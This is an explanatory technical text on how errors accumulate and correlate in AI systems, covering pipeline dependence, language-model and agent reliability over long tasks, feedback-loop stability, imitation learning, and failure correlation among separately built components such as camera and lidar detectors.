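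The camera and lidar models in the running example show the same reversal. If one detection is enough to trigger braking, the dependence in the earlier table raises the number of missed obstacles in 10,000 from 1 to 20. If the car brakes only when both models detect the obstacle, the same dependence lowers the number from 199 to 180. The automatic braking in Ford's Mach-E is closer to the second design. The physical order of the components doesn't determine which column applies. A checker comes after the component whose output it reviews, but if it can catch and correct that component's errors, the two are redundant, and shared blind spots make the system less reliable.

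The success rate of longer chains can vary widely. If each of 100 steps fails on 1 per cent of inputs, the chain succeeds on 99 per cent of inputs when all the steps fail on the same ones, and on none when every step fails on different ones. The product rule gives 37 per cent, which is one of many possible values between these extremes.

### Passing on more than one answer

Long before chatbots, researchers in language processing studied these problems as "cascading errors". A typical pipeline first labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. A parser then used the labels to work out which words depended on which, and a third program might use the parser's output to find the names of people or places.

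The tagger in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models* (Bunescu, 2008) labelled 96.25 per cent of words correctly. If its errors were independent, it would label every word correctly in only 38 per cent of 25-word sentences. The parser was trained only on correct labels, so its training did not prepare it for the tagger's mistakes.

In an ordinary pipeline, the tagger passes only its best guess to the parser. If it gives a word a 60 per cent chance of being a noun and a 40 per cent chance of being a verb, the parser receives only "noun". Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) instead treated the whole pipeline as one probability model. Each stage drew many samples from its possible outputs and passed them on, and the system used the samples to choose the most likely final output. This meant the system could still choose a correct reading that had ranked second at an early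 stage.

Bunescu passed on the probabilities themselves. In the example, the parser would weight evidence for the noun reading by 0.6 and evidence for the verb reading by 0.4. The exact calculation was too slow because some of the parser's features used the labels of four words at once, which gave about 4.5 million combinations for a single link between words. Bunescu therefore treated distant labels as independent and dropped unlikely ones. The share of words that the parser linked correctly rose from 88.51 to 88.70 per cent. The gain was small, but the tagger had left few errors to repair. Bunescu reported that the method helped most when the earlier stages were weak.

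A planner could benefit in the same way. If an object ahead is 60 per cent likely to be a plastic bag and 40 per cent likely to be a child, a classifier that passes on only "bag" removes the information that should make the car slow down. Passing on the probabilities helps only if they are roughly calibrated.

Another remedy is to replace the pipeline with one model that solves all the tasks jointly. Bunescu noted that joint models were usually more accurate but harder to design and run, and that an attempt to combine parsing with identifying who did what to whom had produced negative results.

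### Does a long output decay exponentially?

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it, so a long output is itself a chain. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the product rule to this chain and argued that such models are bound to fail on long outputs. With a 1 per cent error rate per token, an output of 1,000 tokens would be entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

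Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that models often write many coherent pages and correct themselves along the way. In their view, most tokens follow easily from the surrounding text, and only a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, decide whether the output is right. They propose the formula:

P(correct) ≈ (1 - e_key)ᵏ · (1 - e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

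Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, e_key is the error rate for key tokens, and e_non is the error rate for the rest. If 20 of the 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1 per cent error rate, and the rest are always right, the whole output is correct 82 per cent of the time.

This avoids exponential decay only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9 per cent of tokens depended on distant context. If that share stayed constant, accuracy would still decay exponentially, though more slowly. A text of 1,000 tokens would have 90 key tokens and be correct 40 per cent of the time, while a text of 10,000 tokens would have 900 and be correct about 0.01 per cent of the time. They suggest that the number of key tokens levels off because even a book-length argument requires a limited number of critical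 decisions. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark. Their formula also has no term for recovery, although self-correction is part of their case against the product rule.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Data on whole tasks might help settle the question. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives AI agents tasks in software and related fields and records how long people take to do the same tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

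Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model with a constant hazard rate fits these data reasonably well. In this model, an agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of human working time. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, and the 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of all two-day tasks. The product rule predicts the same pattern for a long series of subtasks that must all succeed. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents work through such a series and recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

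The model also predicts that the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across the AI models in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), however, the 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizons. People did not fit the model well either. Their success rate was about 50 per cent on tasks of 1.5 hours and still above 20 per cent at 12 hours, when a constant hazard rate would have reduced it to less than 1 per cent.

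In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change over time. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. The analysis estimated this parameter at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

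The shape matters most when a user needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour, the curves predict these horizons:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord reports that its 99 per cent horizon is 20 times longer than the Weibull's, and he concludes that horizons at such high reliability are deeply uncertain.

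A falling curve also doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose half the tasks have a 0.1 per cent chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 1.9 per cent chance. The average is 1 per cent, and the rate never changes within a task. About 47 per cent of runs fail in the first 100 steps, but only 20 per cent of the surviving runs fail in the next 100, because the survivors are mostly easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

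Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any log-logistic or Weibull curve that seems to show a falling hazard could also come from tasks of varying difficulty whose hazard is constant, or even rising. Fitting the same curve more closely cannot distinguish these explanations, but repeated runs of the same task can help. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls within the task, they both succeed as often as a single run of a task longer than two hours, and if it rises, as often as a single run of a task shorter than two hours.

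Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. In METR's first data release, the estimated hazard rose for the five most capable models. In the second release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The estimated hazard rose for nine of the ten leading models when Zhao used all tasks, but for none of them when he used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

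The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed, and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Zhao could not verify either assumption from the data. Even if the hazard were reliably found to rise, the cause might be that errors accumulate as the agent works, or that long tasks are harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests. Researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations.

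### How earlier mistakes cause new ones

Sinha and colleagues ran such a controlled test on a task that needs no planning. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from -99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Under the product rule, that implies a success rate of about 95 per cent per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

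The success rate of individual turns also fell as the run went on, because the models made new mistakes more often. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old error carried into later totals did not by itself lower the rate.

The success rate could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured the success rate at turn 100. With an error-free history, the success rate was still lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. It fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of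 wrong answers is likely to continue with another one. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but injected errors still made them worse.

By contrast, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, had a stable success rate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, which may explain the result. Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to check their previous total had mixed results, partly because the checking introduced new errors. Taking a majority vote over several samples at each turn helped only slightly. Deleting older turns helped a lot, but this is safe only if the recent turns contain everything the model still needs.

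Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the final sum right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the product rule, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 additions. These models date from 2025, and adding numbers from a list is far simpler than most real work. The researchers also examined recorded failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning, but they identified these cases by hand from descriptions of what had gone wrong.

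*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models' performance fell by 10 to 62 per cent, averaged across subject areas, when the conversation already contained wrong answers. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, more than 75 per cent of the wrong choices by seven open-weight models repeated a mistake from the conversation. The models might have made some of these mistakes anyway, but the effect also appeared with wrong answers that they were otherwise unlikely to choose.

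*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar effect in small models that call software tools. After a call failed, the models tended to repeat it. Telling them not to didn't help, and rewording the error message had almost no effect. The cause was the exact text of the failed call in the model's context. When the researchers replaced that text with a description of what had gone wrong, the models' most likely next call was never an exact repeat.

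In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored the parts of a 400-step task separately, which revealed differences that a single error rate per step would have hidden. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a list of records. At each step it had to add two numbers, recognise whether it had already seen the record, and increase a counter by one. Over 20 runs, its error rate for recognising repeats rose from 0.19 per cent per step in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second. The rise came partly from missing repeats of records that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and partly from mistaking new records for repeats. The error rate for the additions stayed fairly steady, and the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

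Serval then changed the counter in the model's own history to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high when Serval checked again 16 to 20 steps later. Each step was correct given the one before, so the error carried through to every later value. In the earlier formula, b was zero. When an outside program supplied the true count before every record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

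Putting a block of irrelevant prose before each record made the counter go wrong in all 20 runs. Adding a list of the records already seen reduced errors in recognising repeats, but it also made the counter go wrong in all 20 runs. In a further test with irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder of the true count and in none with it.

These results come from one small model, and the outside program always had the right number. Ordinary software can supply the right value for a counter, but not for a judgement such as whether the object ahead is a bag or a child, because the system has no independent source for that answer.

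## What happens when components work in a feedback loop?

In a feedback loop, an error can return to affect the component that made it, whereas in a chain it only passes to later components and then leaves the system. If the camera model in the running example puts the obstacle too far away, the planner brakes too late. At the next measurement, the car is closer to the obstacle and moving faster than it should be, even if that measurement is accurate. Because each deviation depends partly on the one before, errors at successive moments are correlated.

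A loop can also remove errors, since each new measurement gives the planner another chance to correct the car's course. Whether an error grows or shrinks depends on how much of it remains after one pass through the loop.

### Loop gain

Suppose the car is following another vehicle at a fixed distance, and e(t) is the deviation from that distance at step t. A simple model of the loop is:

e(t+1) = g·e(t) + n(t)

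The loop gain g is the share of the deviation that remains after the planner's correction, and n(t) is a new disturbance, such as uneven brake response. At g = 0.5 the planner removes half the deviation at each step, and at g = 0.95 it removes a twentieth.

If the disturbances are independent from step to step, with standard deviation σ, the variance of the deviation settles where σ_e² = g²σ_e² + σ², so σ_e = σ/√(1 - g²). If the disturbance n is the same at every step, as with brakes that always respond a little weakly, the deviation settles at n/(1 - g). The table gives the typical deviation for disturbances of 0.1 m in these two cases and in one between them.

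| Disturbance | g = 0.5 | g = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fresh at each step | 0.12 m | 0.32 m |
| Correlation of 0.9 between successive steps | 0.19 m | 1.15 m |
| The same at every step | 0.20 m | 2.00 m |

Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the deviation almost three times larger if the disturbances are independent from step to step, but ten times larger if they persist. At the higher gain, many past disturbances still contribute to the current deviation. Their contributions combine in the same way as errors from different components, by root-sum-square if the disturbances are independent and by worst-case addition if they persist.

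Even with fresh disturbances, the deviations are correlated. At g = 0.95, two deviations ten steps apart have a correlation of 0.6, and the average of 100 successive deviations is only as precise as the average of about three independent ones. A long recording of one drive can therefore contain much less evidence than the same number of independent measurements.

Measurement errors enter the loop differently, because a planner that reacts weakly to its measurements also reacts weakly to their errors. If it corrects a share 1 - g of the measured deviation, and the measurement is off by m(t), then:

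e(t+1) = g·e(t) - (1 - g)·m(t)

When each measurement has a new random error with a standard deviation of 1 m, the car's deviation has a standard deviation of 0.58 m at g = 0.5 and 0.16 m at g = 0.95, because the slower planner (g = 0.95) in effect averages over many readings. But a constant measurement bias of 0.5 m leaves the car 0.5 m off at either gain. The slower planner also takes longer to react when the vehicle ahead really brakes.

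When g = 1, old disturbances never fade, and new ones add to them without limit. When g is above 1, existing errors grow with each step. At g = 1.05, a single deviation of 0.1 m grows to 13 m in 100 steps.

### The small-gain condition

Real loops contain several components, each with its own gain, which is the largest possible ratio between the size of its output error and the size of its input error. For two components with gains γ₁ and γ₂, the small-gain theorem, a standard result in control theory, gives a condition for keeping errors bounded:

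γ₁γ₂ < 1

In words, an error that travels once round the loop must come back smaller. To see why this is enough, let d₁ and d₂ be the largest disturbances that enter the two components from outside, and u₁ and u₂ the largest errors in their inputs. Each input error is at most the outside disturbance plus what the other component passes on, so u₁ ≤ d₁ + γ₂u₂ and u₂ ≤ d₂ + γ₁u₁. Substituting the second into the first gives:

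u₁ ≤ (d₁ + γ₂d₂)/(1 - γ₁γ₂)

If two components have gains of 2 and 0.4, the product of the gains is 0.8, and a disturbance entering the first component can grow to at most five times its original size.

Many loops that break this condition are still stable, because the condition covers only the sizes of errors, not their directions. Braking and steering loops work because the correction opposes the error, and such loops can be stable even at a high gain. Stability also depends on the timing of the correction. If the planner subtracts half of the current deviation at each step, the deviation halves each time, but if it subtracts half of what the deviation was three steps earlier, the car overshoots by more each time.

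The condition is hard to check for learned components because an engineer would need to find the largest ratio over every input the component might receive. A model that responds smoothly to ordinary inputs may be far more sensitive to unusual ones. At a braking threshold, the ratio has no upper limit.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

In the linear model, new disturbances are equally large wherever the car is. But a learned component is usually less accurate on inputs further from its training data, and in a loop its own errors can lead to such inputs.

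Researchers have studied this problem most closely in imitation learning, where a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that the learner's actions influence its later inputs, so the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same source fails. They showed that the learner's total error can therefore grow with the square of the task's length.

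Suppose the learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, the task lasts T steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in situations the expert would also have reached, so the probability that it ever makes a mistake is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may face situations that no demonstration covered, where nothing limits its error rate, and it can incur a loss of up to 1 on each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. The expected extra loss is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

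For example, suppose a driving model makes 10 decisions per second and averages one mistake per 10,000 decisions in the situations an expert driver encounters. In a 100-second drive, it makes 1,000 decisions. If mistakes have no lasting effect, the expected number of wrong decisions is 0.1. If the first mistake puts the car off course for good, the expected number of decisions made off course is 48. If the drive is twice as long, these numbers rise to 0.2 and 187.

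*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) reports the effect in two video games. In a kart race, a controller learned to steer from a person's laps, but training on more laps didn't make it fall off the track less often. The laps were all very similar, so they didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the learner had no example to follow when it ended up right against one, and it often stayed stuck.

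### Training on the learner's own mistakes

The remedy was an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains the learner on the expert's demonstrations. It then repeatedly lets the learner act, asks the expert for the correct action in every situation the learner reaches, adds these answers to the training data, and trains the learner again. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

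With this change, the total extra cost is at most uTε. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which DAgger's training data now cover, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. The bound comes from comparing a run where the expert takes over from the learner after step t with a run where the expert takes over one step earlier. The two runs differ in a single decision, and it takes T such comparisons to get from a run controlled entirely by the learner to one controlled entirely by the expert.

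The loss is of order εT only if u stays small as T grows, meaning that the expert could recover from a wrong decision within a few steps. If recovery adds at most 5 to the loss, the driving model's expected extra loss over 1,000 decisions is at most 0.5. The expert could recover from a slight drift within the lane, for example. If a wrong decision can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

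DAgger also requires an expert to label the situations that the learner creates, which on a real road could mean letting a learner that drives badly control the car. Some model of the chosen type must perform well on all the collected situations together, and the required number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, a condition that neural networks generally don't meet.

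How much DAgger helps also depends on how strongly the learner's output affects its next input. In a handwriting test, the only feedback was the previously predicted letter, which the model used to help read the next one. DAgger raised the share of correctly read letters from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent, a much smaller gain than in the kart race.

### Can demonstrations alone be enough?

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead fixes the number of demonstrations, and shows that the learner's total loss can be kept to linear growth in T without further help from the expert. The proof bounds the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run, rather than the error rate at each step. This probability need not grow with T if the same model makes the decisions at every step.

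The result requires the logarithmic loss and a type of model that can represent the expert exactly. The linear growth also requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not increase with task length when measured on a scale independent of that length. Foster and colleagues accept that copying from demonstrations can be unstable in practice, and say that existing theory is often too coarse to explain why.

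*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model often cannot meet the requirement to represent the expert because robots and people perceive and move differently. If a human driver slows down because of something the car's sensors cannot detect, more demonstrations won't teach the car to do the same. The learner then cannot avoid some mistakes, and it needs to interact with its environment to learn which ones it can recover from.

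Continuous actions create a further difficulty. A learner can choose exactly the same chess move as an expert, but it will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some control problems, the error of any smooth, deterministic learner grows exponentially with T, relative to its error on the expert's data, even though the system is stable, so that disturbances die away by themselves.

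In their construction, the learner faces one of two possible systems, and the demonstrations don't reveal which. The expert behaviour that stabilizes one system destabilizes the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands or random ones led to larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate. Both approaches did better in the end than every learned controller.

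These problems are worst cases chosen to be hard. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions but showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues found that copying works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. A learner can also avoid the exponential growth in their hard examples if its actions depend on more than the current state. But they proved that if the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in every case.

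One popular method that uses more than the current state is action chunking, in which a robot predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before looking again, temporarily opening the feedback loop. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested several explanations for its success on 90 simulated tasks. On some tasks, a robot that chose a new action at every step did as well as with chunking, provided it based each action on an observation from several steps earlier. On others, this delay explained only part of the benefit, and the rest came from combining predictions made at different delays, much as an ensemble combines models. In traffic, however, a car that acts on old observations reacts later to a child stepping into the road.

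### Perception error models

Simulating every image and laser reflection in a loop that contains a camera or lidar model takes a lot of computation and is never fully realistic. Engineers can instead replace the whole perception system with a perception error model, which is a statistical description of the system's errors. The model takes the true positions of the objects and returns what the perception system might have reported, which can leave out real objects, add ones that aren't there, and contain noise and bias.

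A description of a component's errors has to include how long they last. Suppose a camera model processes 10 frames per second and misses an obstacle in 1 frame out of 100. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance that it misses the obstacle in all 10 frames of a given second is 1 in 10²⁰. If each miss has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame, that chance rises to about 1 in 260, even though the model still misses the obstacle in 1 frame out of 100 overall.

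*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) introduces a learned model of perception errors that generates the detections for a whole scene at once. Earlier models usually altered each object separately, so they couldn't reproduce errors shared by a group, such as a row of parked cars, or the same object detected twice. The researchers trained versions of EMPERROR to imitate three camera-based detectors on recordings of real traffic, then fed the generated detections to a simple planner that had learned from human driving.

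When the planner used the detectors' actual output, its planned path for the next three seconds hit another object in 3.2 to 3.4 per cent of scenes. The rate was almost the same, 3.4 to 3.6 per cent, with EMPERROR's most typical errors. The researchers then searched for errors that would cause a collision but were still plausible under EMPERROR. These errors raised the collision rate to between 5.9 and 6.3 per cent, up to 85 per cent higher than with the typical errors. Some of them made the planner brake suddenly or accelerate for no reason.

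The errors in these successful attacks were no larger overall than those of the one real detector used for comparison. They were dangerous because of their direction and the way they combined, so measuring only the average size of a detector's errors would not have revealed the problem.

The 85 per cent figure is a worst case and does not estimate how often such collisions would happen, because the search could try up to five times to cause a collision in each scene. The test also left the loop open. The planner made one plan, which the researchers compared with the recorded movements of the other road users. The car never moved, so later detections could not correct the plan or make it worse. The experiment is a form of fault injection, the deliberate insertion of errors as a test. It measures the planner's sensitivity, which is only one part of the loop's gain.

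### Proving that a loop stays stable

Two control analyses do model the feedback loop, but with much simpler error models. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a car following another. At each step, the car's perception randomly detects or misses the vehicle ahead, and the chance of a miss depends on whether the previous step was a miss. The measurements also contain noise and a bounded bias, and the controller uses different settings during misses.

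Yan and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for stability. They multiply the squared deviation by a weight assigned to each perception state. The condition is that, without noise and bias, this weighted value would shrink on average from one step to the next, whichever state the system is in. If the condition holds, the mean squared deviation eventually stays below a fixed limit even with noise and bias, though stronger noise or bias raises that limit. The deviation may grow during misses, as long as it shrinks enough at other times.

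The pattern of misses matters, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the deviation grows by 20 per cent in every step with a miss and shrinks by 20 per cent in every other step, and perception misses 40 per cent of steps. If the misses are independent, the mean squared deviation changes by a factor of 0.4 × 1.2² + 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.96 per step, so it shrinks towards zero. If instead a miss follows a miss with probability 0.7 and a detection with probability 0.2 (the values in one of Yan and colleagues' simulations), perception still misses 40 per cent of steps, but in longer runs, and the mean squared deviation eventually grows by about 10 per cent per step.

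The companion analysis, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), treats time as continuous and leaves out bias. Its simulations compared a controller designed for missed detections and noise with three common alternatives. When perception missed the vehicle ahead about 11 per cent of the time and that vehicle held a constant speed, all four controllers kept the car stable. When perception missed it about 43 per cent of the time and its speed varied, only the new controller kept the car stable, and the other three led to collisions.

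Both proofs assume that the car's motion is linear and that the designer knows the miss probabilities and the noise level in advance. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these vary with weather, traffic and lighting. The controller must also detect a miss as it happens, because it changes its settings at that moment. In the simulated car, it still receives an estimate of the relative speed during a miss. Both conditions are plausible when a car loses sight of a vehicle it has been tracking. If the camera and lidar models have never detected an obstacle, the controller receives no signal to change its settings and no speed estimate.

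## Why do separately built components fail on the same inputs?

Building components separately doesn't make their failures independent, because different teams can find the same inputs hard. Developers who want redundant components to fail independently usually use this approach. Makers of aircraft and railway control software, for example, have had several teams write the same program without talking to one another. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment showed that failures weren't independent in one set of programs written separately.

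### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled this idea by treating the building of a component as a random draw from all the components that the same development process could have produced. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a component drawn this way fails on input x. For a learned component, if the whole project were repeated a thousand times with different engineers, newly collected data and new random starting values, and 91 of the resulting models missed a particular obstacle, θ for that obstacle would be about 0.091.

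Now draw two components independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence.

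Suppose two teams each build a camera model for the vehicle to the same brief. As in the earlier day-and-night example, 90 per cent of obstacles have θ = 0.001, and the 10 per cent that appear at night have θ = 0.091. Each model then misses 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 1 per cent of obstacles. The share that both miss is:

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² = 0.083 per cent

This is about eight times the 0.01 per cent expected under independence, although neither team influenced the other. When the first model misses an obstacle, there is a 91 per cent chance that it is night, so the second model's chance of missing the same obstacle is 8.3 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, makes the same argument about two emergency cooling pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably stressful, so the other is more likely to fail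 too.

The table shows how much depends on the spread of θ. Each model misses 100 obstacles in 10,000 in every row.

| Difficulty of the obstacles | Both models miss, in 10,000 |
|---|---:|
| All have θ = 0.01 | 1 |
| 90% have θ = 0.001 and 10% have θ = 0.091 | 8.3 |
| 95% have θ = 0 and 5% have θ = 0.2 | 20 |
| 99% have θ = 0 and 1% have θ = 1 | 100 |

The third row would produce the 20 double misses in the opening table of dependent misses. In the last row, the second model is useless.

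Eckhardt and Lee warn that a low failure rate does not show that components fail independently. Two models that rarely miss an obstacle will still fail together if all their misses happen in the same fog. Failures can be independent even when they are common, as with two models that each miss 30 per cent of obstacles in all conditions. Making each model more accurate may not do much to reduce the failures they share. If both teams eliminated every daytime miss, each model's miss rate would fall from 1 to 0.91 per cent, but the number of double misses would stay at 8.3 in 10,000.

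Adding more components also helps less than it would if they failed independently. A third camera model misses 9.1 per cent of the night obstacles that the other two have missed, so all three miss about 75 obstacles in a million instead of 1. Eckhardt and Lee calculated a larger example with a majority vote and an invented spread of difficulty, in which 99 per cent of inputs caused no failures. The system needed 17 programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the programs had failed independently.

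### Components from different processes

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to components that come from different development processes, A and B. Each process has its own difficulty function. On a given input x, both components fail with probability θA(x)·θB(x). The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

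P(both fail) = E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

If A and B are the same process, the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. But a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the camera model has trouble at night and the lidar model has trouble with dark, wet surfaces, which reflect little laser light back to the sensor.

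| Situation | Share of obstacles | Camera model, θA | Lidar model, θB | Both miss, in 10,000 obstacles overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary daytime obstacle | 80% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Night | 10% | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Dark, wet surface by day | 10% | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.09 |
| All obstacles | 100% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.19 |

Each model still misses 1 per cent of obstacles, but both miss the same obstacle only 0.19 times in 10,000, about a fifth of the rate expected if their errors were independent.

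This advantage is fragile. There could be a fourth situation in which both models always miss the obstacle, perhaps because spray from a lorry hides it. If this happens with only 1 obstacle in 12,000, the advantage over independence disappears. If it happens with 1 in 1,000, each model's miss rate rises only from 1 to 1.1 per cent, but double misses rise to about 10 in 10,000, more than eight times the independent value. A developer would have to rule out even very rare shared difficulties before claiming a negative covariance.

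In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way at the time to justify a claim that component failures in a real system were negatively correlated. They knew of one data set with a negative correlation, from an experiment in which researchers had deliberately planted errors in programs, and they called that case contrived.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compares thousands of human-written programs for three small contest tasks with thousands written by 14 language models, using records of which tests each program failed. Having so many programs for each task made it possible to estimate the difficulty of each test directly. Pairs of programs from the same source failed together more often than independence predicts. Pairs of one human-written and one model-written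 program usually did better, and on one task some groups of these pairs failed together less often than independence predicts. Almeida and colleagues call this a rare instance. Contest tasks are also much simpler than industrial software.

Using different processes can still help when the covariance is positive. Since (θA - θB)² is never negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. Engineers therefore sometimes force diversity by requiring teams to use different programming languages or testing methods. In Almeida and colleagues' human-written programs, pairs in closely related languages such as C and C++ gained the least, while pairs in dissimilar languages came closer to independence. Littlewood and Miller proved that when any one working component is enough, spreading the components evenly over the available processes is best, other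 things being equal. For example, with five components and three processes, AABBC is better than AAABC.

Components of different types often differ in reliability, so a pair that fails independently can still fail together more often than a pair with correlated errors. For example, a lidar model that missed 10 per cent of obstacles in all conditions would fail independently of the camera model, but the two would still both miss the same 10 obstacles in 10,000. Two camera models from the same process both miss only 8.3, because the second camera model is much more reliable than the lidar model.

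### Where shared difficulty comes from

Separately built components sometimes fail on the same input because it lacks the information they need. If a parked van completely hides a child, no model that relies on the car's cameras can detect the child, whoever built it. Noise and ambiguity have the same effect to a lesser degree. Two models that share a camera will also both miss an obstacle when mud covers the lens. More varied training cannot restore the missing information, so the remedy is a different sensor or viewpoint.

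A specification can lead everyone who works from it to make the same mistake. In one of Almeida and colleagues' tasks, a program receives two numbers, i and j, and has to examine every number between them. About 43 per cent of the human-written programs failed 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, which is exactly the number of tests in which i is larger than j. Many programmers probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. The programs from commercial language models failed these tests only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The makers of a camera model and a lidar model could similarly make the same mistake if their common brief didn't say whether a load sticking out behind a lorry counts as part of the obstacle.

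Shared labels can also hide the errors they cause. If the same annotators mark the lorry's rear wheels as its end and ignore the load, both models learn to report too long a distance. If these annotators also labelled the test set, both wrong answers will match its labels, and even comparing the two models on it won't reveal the problem.

Shared training data is a likely reason different language models make similar mistakes. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models inherit common biases from overlapping collections of public code, though they did not test this explanation. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also found that groups of programs that failed on the same inputs included programs written by different agents and in different programming languages.

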